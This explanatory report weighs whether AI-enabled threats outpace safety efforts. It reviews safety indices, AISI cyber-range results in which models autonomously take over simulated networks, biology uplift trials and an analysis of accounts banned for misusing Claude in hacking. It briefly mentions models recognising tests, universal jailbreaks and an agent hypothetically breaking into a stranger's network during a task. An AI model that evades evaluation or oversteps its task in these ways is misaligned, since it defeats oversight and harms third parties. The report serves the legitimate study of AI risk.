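# Are AI-Enabled Threats Growing Faster Than the AI Industry's Safety Efforts?

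## What the claim says and how a gap could be measured

AI-enabled threats are harms that someone could cause, or cause more easily, with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or that an AI system could cause through its own unintended actions. Such threats could come from a criminal who has a chatbot write malicious code, a novice who gets AI help with a biological weapon, or an AI program that breaks into a stranger's network while working on a task its owner set. The AI industry's safety efforts consist of public promises, spending on research and staff, and technical measures to keep models from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. Since late 2025, a number of researchers, institutes and officials have argued that the threats are growing faster than these efforts. Others disagree, for reasons that have little in common.

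The argument mostly concerns general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which handle many kinds of tasks. It increasingly concerns AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models.

### Four versions of the claim

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, makes the claim most bluntly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had eight outside experts grade eight AI companies on 35 indicators. It concluded that a "widening gap between capability and safety" left the industry "structurally unprepared" for the risks it was creating. The experts graded against absolute standards, so a grade measures how a company performed at the time, not how far its models' capabilities had outpaced its safety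 work. The institute called the gap "widening" because no company had scored above a D on existential safety (plans to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control) for two editions in a row, while the companies sped up their plans for human-level and superhuman AI.

The index also shows a different gap, between what companies publish about safety and what they do. Cumming (2025) refers to this gap in the headline of the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, but uses the word "gap" there for the lead of the best-scoring companies over the rest.

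In the next edition, the criticism shifted to safety commitments, which are public promises by AI companies about testing, safeguards, disclosure or stopping work. One kind is the pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger level without adequate protection. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated the finding, contrasting stronger models with weaker promises.

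Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, on which more than 100 experts worked with advice from nominees of over 30 countries. When the second edition came out in February 2026, he said in a press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), that the gap between the pace of technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" remained a critical challenge. That is a weaker claim than saying the gap is widening. In the report itself, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat the trends separately, and the trends differ in direction. AI's abilities had risen, evidence of its use in real cyberattacks had grown, and reliable testing before release had become harder. But 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents say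 which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them, so counting them would show progress on safety, but only in promises. The report's central problem is an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks comes slowly, so governments must choose between acting early on rules that may not work and waiting while people are exposed.

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* says the infrastructure for responsible AI is "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". Deployment can grow quickly even if AI's abilities don't improve, and "responsible AI" covers fairness and privacy as well as danger. The report's evidence is mixed. The average score on an index of company transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, but the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy also fell, from 24% to 11%.

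The fourth version has the widest backing. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 40 scientists and experts from every region wrote that AI capabilities are "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". The six difficulties they list under that heading all concern testing. For example, developers design most of the safety tests of their own products, and models may have memorised published answers or may recognise that they are being tested. Elsewhere the panel compares capabilities with methods of risk management. The press release that the United Nations (2026) issued on 1 July compares them with current safeguards, and Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, an article for UN News, compares them with rules. These are four different claims based on one document. New laws would address Dickinson's claim but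 would not fix tests that models can recognise.

### What the doubters deny

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the best-known sceptical view in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They hold that AI is a general-purpose technology like earlier ones and that society should meet its dangers mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In slides of the same title, based on the paper, Narayanan divides the route from a method to its effects into invention, innovation and diffusion, and notes a big gap between models and products. The pair do not dispute that models improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions for 2026 proved "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong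 about its social effects.

Kapoor and Narayanan's position on deliberate misuse is narrower than the label suggests. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs but does not hold back an attacker, who has no company to reorganise. For misuse, they rely on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must invest to offset a given investment by an attacker. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and are free to anyone. Defenders ended up more secure because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore deny that a model's power determines who gains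 from it, or that restricting models is the best defence. They do expect trouble along the way, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, doubts that AI has the abilities claimed for it. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that talk of AI's danger is "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). On this view, the warnings advertise the product and distract from the harm the companies already do to the environment and workers. A September instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that company leaders invite this suspicion when they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up the technology.

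Some critics of this kind think fear persuades regulators to leave the problem to the companies, but David Sacks fears the opposite. Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI and crypto czar and still an adviser in September 2026, said that month in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off a new push for AI legislation, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Gizmodo reported that he had earlier blamed Anthropic for a regulatory frenzy that was hurting startups. In June, he also warned that limits on access to the most advanced American models could undercut the president's strategy for the race with other countries, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides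 Trump's tech allies* (2026).

This worry is called regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. According to a July instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. Sacks, then, denies both that the fear is in proportion and that new rules are the remedy. The charge of capture does not depend on how fast abilities or defences are growing.

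### From ability to harm

Much of the disagreement comes from treating what AI systems can do and the harm they cause as a single quantity. Several steps separate a test score from actual harm, and each step has its own kind of evidence.

Ability is what a model can do in a test. Testers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The success rate matters a good deal. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The PR Newswire release on the same report gives the figure as "multiple hours" and omits the word "reliably". If a time horizon grows exponentially, its growth can be expressed as a doubling time. The United Nations panel cites a study that found a doubling time of four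 to seven months for certain software tasks.

Writing software is not a threat in itself, so testers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where they can test multi-step attacks. Others measure uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much AI adds to a threat, but companies do not always run them. The Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that Anthropic, its top scorer, had left a human uplift trial out of its latest round of risk assessment.

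A model's abilities do no damage until someone tries to misuse them, and who tries depends partly on who can get the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker can no longer enforce safeguards. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months at most, counting access through companies' paid services as well. If they are right, any protection from keeping a model closed is brief.

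Attempts can also fail. A would-be bioterrorist with a perfect AI tutor still has to buy materials, get at specialised equipment and acquire the kind of laboratory skill that nobody writes down. Each of those steps gives defenders a place to intervene, whether or not AI played any part. And successful attacks differ enormously in what they cost: one break-in wastes an afternoon and another shuts down a hospital. In rough form:

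expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Better models can raise all three factors (the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success), but other things affect them too. If a new model doubles the chance of success while better backups halve the damage from each success, expected harm stays the same, even though every test of the model shows greater ability. Expected harm can also double with no change in ability if twice as many people try.

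An AI system can cause harm by its own actions, without a malicious user. The risk then depends on how often models act with access to real systems and how well containment works. Containment means the measures that keep a model from acting on outside systems during testing or training.

### From promise to working measure

Safety efforts also go through stages. A company promises a safety measure, spends money on it and puts it in place, and the measure then works or doesn't. Counting what companies have done at one stage is a poor guide to what happens at the next.

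Promises are the easiest to count because companies publish them. But reviewers for the December 2025 Future of Life Institute index found that companies' practices still lacked measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for action. If a framework sets no threshold that outsiders can check, they can't tell whether the company has followed it. In the July 2026 edition, the institute's reviewers called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what several companies do.

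Spending is a somewhat more direct measure of action, but how much safety it buys is unknown. In the survey that Stanford HAI used, 48% of organisations named budgets as an obstacle to responsible AI and 59% named knowledge gaps, so a larger budget would solve only part of the problem.

A safeguard is a technical measure to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. Safeguards can run on every conversation and still be weak. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, but every model tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around its defences. The most serious failure of this sort is a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past a model's safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. Public policy has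 a similar weakness. The United Nations panel found that dozens of governance instruments are in force around the world, but their effectiveness is rarely measured.

The sequence can also start with a legal requirement, without an earlier voluntary promise. Chinese law requires developers to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and for that reason the Future of Life Institute credited them with firmer baseline accountability than Western companies on some indicators. Much protection also comes from outside the AI industry, including from laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA, software makers that patch their products, and banks that catch fraud. A tally of AI companies' efforts misses this protection, and the omission matters most to people who, like Kapoor and Narayanan, think defence should come from resilience.

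### Three readings of "gap"

Threats and safety efforts are measured in different units, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Measures of threat include hours of expert work, counts of incidents and dollars of loss, while safety efforts are measured by letter grades, budgets, the share of attacks that a filter blocks and the number of days before a patch arrives. To convert between them, researchers would need to know how much defence offsets a given amount of offence for each kind of attack. This is called the offence-defence balance, and it is unknown for most threats.

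People who speak of a gap may mean any of three things:

- A difference in level: how much larger the threat is than the defence on a given date. This needs a common unit, and few pairs of measurements have one.
- A difference in growth rate: whether the threat multiplies faster than the defence. Rates per year need no common unit, but a doubled time horizon and a doubled safety budget are equal only on paper, and a letter grade cannot double at all.
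- A delay in time: how many months pass between a model gaining an ability and an adequate defence against it being ready. Months are the same on both sides. The difficulty lies in deciding which defence matches which ability, and when it is good enough.

A hypothetical example shows how these differ. It assumes a common unit, which is missing in practice. Its two doubling times, 8 months and 4.7 months, are like those researchers report from tests of dangerous abilities.

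A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, which is about 2.8 when T = 8 and about 5.9 when T = 4.7. If defence is always where the threat was six months earlier, the ratio of threat to defence is 2^(6/T), or about 1.7 for the slower growth and 2.4 for the faster. This ratio stays constant over time because it depends only on T. The absolute difference is a fixed share of the threat, so it grows at the same rate as the threat.

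| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubling every 8 months** | | | |
| Threat | 100 | 283 | 800 |
| Defence, 6 months behind | 59 | 168 | 476 |
| Difference | 41 | 115 | 324 |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| **Doubling every 4.7 months** | | | |
| Threat | 100 | 587 | 3,445 |
| Defence, 6 months behind | 41 | 242 | 1,422 |
| Difference | 59 | 345 | 2,023 |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

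In the slower case, the gap measured as a delay is six months at the start and still six months two years later. Measured by growth rates, there is no gap, because the rates are identical. Measured as a difference in level, the gap has grown eightfold. Three analysts with the same data could therefore correctly report that the gap is steady, absent or growing rapidly.

If growth speeds up from the first rate to the second and defenders keep their delay at six months, the ratio against them rises from 1.7 to 2.4, because there is more growth in six months than before. To keep the ratio at 1.7, they would have to cut their delay to about three and a half months.

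The readings can also conflict when defence is growing faster than the threat. If the threat starts at 100 and doubles every 8 months, and the defence starts at 10 and doubles every 6, then after a year the threat is 283 and the defence 40. The ratio has fallen from 10 to about 7 and the delay from roughly 27 months to 23, but the difference in level has grown from 90 to 243. That difference would keep growing until nearly six years after the start, about ten months before defence caught up.

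## How fast dangerous abilities grow in tests

Much of the public evidence on how fast dangerous AI abilities are growing concerns hacking. A large share of that evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that has tested leading models since November 2023. AISI calculates time horizons from models' results on short, separate hacking exercises, and it also tests models on cyber ranges. Biology is harder to test because a fully realistic trial would require making a dangerous pathogen, so researchers rely on exam-style questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work.

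### How AISI calculates a time horizon

In each exercise, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for instance by taking a program apart to see how it works or by attacking a website. AISI first sets the exercise's length as the time a human expert would need. It described this method in spring 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then it had timed experts on over a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest exercise would take an expert 12 hours.

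AISI then has the models attempt each exercise using at most 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It gives them only a simple scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results.

Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, and the horizon marks how far a model gets before they fall too low. AISI took this approach from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, of this form:

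chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × 0.25^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task.

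AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Its 80% horizon was 16 minutes, but that figure applies only to a budget of 2.5 million tokens and to tasks like those in AISI's set.

Finally, AISI takes the most capable models at each date, fits an exponential curve through their horizons, and calculates the doubling time from that curve. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and does not offer it as a forecast.

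### The doubling time falls

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time was eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months at 80% reliability.

The two estimates cover different periods, though. The eight-month figure also appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for growth from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI called it an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. On this evidence, progress did speed up, but the change may have begun in late 2024 rather than in the three months between the estimates.

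The curve is based on so few models that one unusual model could have distorted it. AISI checked by leaving out each model in turn, and the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Those limits correspond to 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth over a year, so even the slower rate is nearly twice the 2.8-fold growth that the November estimate implies.

METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill related to hacking, show a similar speed-up. AISI used them to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, again at 80% reliability. Because METR uses different tasks, the agreement makes it unlikely that the speed-up is a quirk of AISI's exercises. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, since both organisations measure difficulty by how long tasks take people.

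In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either doubling time implied. At one doubling every 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months for the horizon to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours, but within nine months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's exercises of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

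### Where the method breaks down

AISI needs failures to calculate a time horizon, and by spring 2026 it had almost none. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token cap. The time horizon, the task length at which success drops to 80%, was therefore somewhere beyond the longest exercise, and AISI had no good way to put an upper limit on it.

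AISI caps tokens partly because, without a cap, models failed too rarely for it to calculate horizons. The cap also keeps old and new models comparable by giving them the same token budget. But 2.5 million tokens is not much for a serious attack, and AISI allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, so the capped results understate what models can do. They probably understate the growth rate too, because recent models gain the most from a larger budget.

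The human times are also uncertain, especially for the six longest exercises, where AISI had only a few timed runs. If every exercise really took experts half as long as AISI thought, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But if only the long exercises took half as long, one full doubling in the most recent results would not have happened.

The time a task takes people is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for AI, which struggles with some quick tasks and easily completes others that take people hours. Six long exercises are a small sample of real attackers' work, and a different six could have given a shorter or longer horizon.

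### The first two cyber ranges

The cyber ranges are more complex than the separate exercises, because a mistake early in a long attack can ruin everything after it. In AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, the model tries to steal data from a protected internal database on a simulated company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software operates. The second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

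AISI made both ranges easier to attack than a real network. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with internal access. AISI had also planted a vulnerable route for the model to find.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no point at which the gains levelled off. A model's score on a range therefore depends partly on how much computing the tester allows.

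In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A newer version then solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at about 26% to 88% for 6 successes and 7% to 65% for 3. The evidence is stronger that models have gone from no successes to several.

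Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, argued in April that Mythos Preview's gains on shorter exercises were incremental and that several laboratories' models had been developing the same ability for over a year. Bowley accepted that the result on The Last Ones was more significant, but calculated that a human expert would do the same job faster, more cheaply and more reliably. That was a fair objection to a model that often failed, but it depended on prices and success rates that changed before the end of the year.

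### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next major test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. This time AISI planted no route for the models to find. It wanted to see whether they could "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a network that experts had tried to secure (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

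*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. A model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave the model that goal and no further guidance.

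AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
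| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in a row are also fairly strong evidence of reliability, since a model that could solve the range only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. Bowley's case for the human expert looks much weaker against a model that costs $168 and succeeds this reliably, although AISI has not said how long a human attacker would need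 on Zero Energy. AISI took five months to build the network, and some headlines compared that figure with the model's five hours.

The models' methods surprised AISI more than their speed. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

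AISI also listed many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the released versions. The range had automated protections, but no security team or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. One Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

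The most awkward problem was that AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a fairly secure network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

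The tests may also understate what the models can do. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is therefore less informative than the newer models' success, as AISI acknowledged that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### How hard a target, and what to do about it

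AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber-security, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model qualifies for that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion, but whether the result meets it depends on whether a range with no active defenders counts as a hardened target.

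An outside test found that GPT-6 Astra had improved more at attacking systems than at avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reported that the model scored 100% on its individual network-attack exercises, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, up from 51%. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The small gain on evasion matters because Zero Energy had no security team to evade.

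The NCSC responded to AISI's announcement the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main judgements. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they react in time.

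The NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also told them to disconnect whatever does not need to be on the internet, patch the rest within hours and replace old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. The agency admitted that none of this advice is new, but it now thinks organisations have less time to follow it. It also expects downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

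### Biology: questions and written plans

The most dramatic results in biology come from question tests. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry, covering laboratory techniques, experiment design and the interpretation of software output. People with doctorates or similar professional experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set.

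In 2022, the best models' score on a biology test was 40% lower than the experts' score, in relative terms. The best models passed the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 their score was 60% higher. Their actual scores rose from about 23% to about 61% over that period, so they still got more than a third of the test wrong in 2025.

AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two AI models graded the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential component was missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. In tests of advice on failed experiments, the best models did up to 90% better than human experts. They were less successful at designing plasmids, the small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering.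 Models could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to assemble them in the right order.

These data stop in October 2025, so current models may well do better. But even perfect scores would not show whether an untrained person could use the answers. A beginner may ask poor questions and get poor answers, or may miss a mistake that an expert would spot at once. Testing whether novices can use the answers requires an uplift trial, in which some novices get AI and others do not.

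### What novices achieve with AI

In one such comparison, AISI had people without a scientific background write protocols for viral recovery, the production of live virus from its genetic material. One group used leading AI models, and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure compares odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it does not mean the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the same ratio would put the AI group at about 54%. If half had, the AI group would be at about 82%. The effect is large in either case, but it concerns a written protocol, and nobody in the comparison had to make the virus.

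*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together represent the steps of building a virus from genetic material. Active Site had registered its plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

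AI had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a more than twofold improvement.

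Only nine people finished the sequence, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect on the main outcome. A modest benefit on each task could still matter. Suppose a procedure has three independent steps and novices have a 40% chance of completing each, so 6.4% complete all three. If AI raises each chance 1.4-fold, to 56%, about 17.6% complete all three, nearly three times as many. The trial found no sign of a gain that large, but it was too small to exclude one.

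The AISI comparison and the Active Site trial are compatible. A model that writes good instructions can help most with the written part of the work. In the laboratory, a novice also has to keep cells alive, handle tiny volumes of liquid and notice when something has gone wrong, and in 2025 AI advice made little measurable difference to whether novices completed the work. On present evidence, a model's lead over experts on question tests greatly overstates how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory.

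The null result, however, comes from mid-2025 models, and more than half a year passed before the findings appeared. That delay is longer than the doubling time AISI estimated in February for cyber tasks. Biology may not move at the same rate, but a trial that takes this long will usually describe models that its readers have stopped using. Such trials still come closer to measuring the right thing than the quick tests do, even though the quick tests use up-to-date models.

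### What a higher score does to the threat

Doubling a model's time horizon does not double the danger, even at the first step from ability to harm, because the chance of success follows the S-shaped curve. Suppose an attack would take an expert eight hours, and a model has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If b is 1, the model succeeds about 12% of the time. After five doublings, its horizon is 32 times as long, but its chance of success is about 81%, less than seven times what it was. Further doublings add little to that chance, which cannot exceed 100%, but they matter for harder targets that were previously out of reach.

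How much harm a longer horizon leads to depends on how well defended the targets are. If most organisations are easy to break into, models became capable enough to do so some time ago, and further progress adds little to the threat. If most are about as well defended as Zero Energy, the threat may have grown a great deal in the second half of 2026. AISI's tests cannot show which is true, because that would take a survey of real networks.

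The ranges also don't provide a growth rate. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much, so the eight months between the two results are not enough to calculate a doubling time. The results do show that models are passing AISI's tests faster than it can build new ones. A model's failure on a hard test offers some reassurance, even if a larger budget might have changed the result. Once every new model passes, the test no longer offers that reassurance, and its scores can't show how much more dangerous the next model is.

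Attackers may not need the newest abilities. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the NCSC of a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap downloadable models, and the agency saw only tools that a typical attacker could already get. More people were attempting attacks, and each could do so faster and at lower cost. A test of the best model's ability would not have detected this rise in attacks.

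## How much harm with AI has been recorded

No single count covers all the harm people do with AI. AI companies count the accounts they ban for misuse, security firms count the break-ins they investigate, police count victims' complaints, and researchers count news reports of AI causing harm. Some of these counts began too recently to show a trend.

### What Anthropic saw attackers do

AI companies can read what attackers ask their models to do, but victims and police rarely can. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as breaking in or stealing data. Together, the accounts used Anthropic's Claude models for all 14 tactics.

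Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds (560 accounts) used Claude to develop malicious software, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts, and lateral movement was a better sign of a high score than any other technique.

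The scale combines how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Risk formulas usually multiply factors like these, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted a serious attempt to count even if it had no known victim. A worrying case can therefore score high even if no one was harmed.

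The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concluded that more attackers were using AI and that their activity was riskier. The figures are better evidence of riskier activity than of more attackers, since the share can rise while the number of attackers falls. The 832 accounts are also a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

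Changes in what the attackers asked for are harder to explain by better detection. In the second half of the year, they used Claude 8.9% more often to look up user accounts on a victim's system and 6.2% more often to automate data theft. They used it 12% less often to build tools and 8.6% less often for phishing, which tricks people with fake messages. These shifts are modest, but they mean attackers were asking for more help once inside a network.

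The *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon, used a slightly earlier version of the same data, with 793 accounts. Fewer than 1% of them were at high or critical risk, so the rise from 33% to 56% was almost entirely a shift from low to medium risk.

To see how unusual the attackers' requests were, Verizon also counted the known hacking tools and malicious programs that already did the same thing as each technique. The median technique had 55, and fewer than 2.5% had one or none, so most attackers were asking Claude for things they could have found elsewhere. But this method could not have detected a completely new technique, because the catalogue Verizon used lists only known ones. It has no entry, for example, for an AI agent that runs an attack and decides what to do next.

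### What investigators found at the victims' end

Of the techniques for getting into a network that attackers worked on with Claude, 44% involved phishing. Yet phishing's share of the break-ins in Verizon's own data has barely moved in several years. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a security specialist's blog post, puts that share at 16% (jcmunera, 2026). It should have grown if AI had made phishing much more effective against organisations. Verizon suggests that better-written messages may not be fooling more employees, and that criminals may have had more success against individuals, whom its report does not cover.

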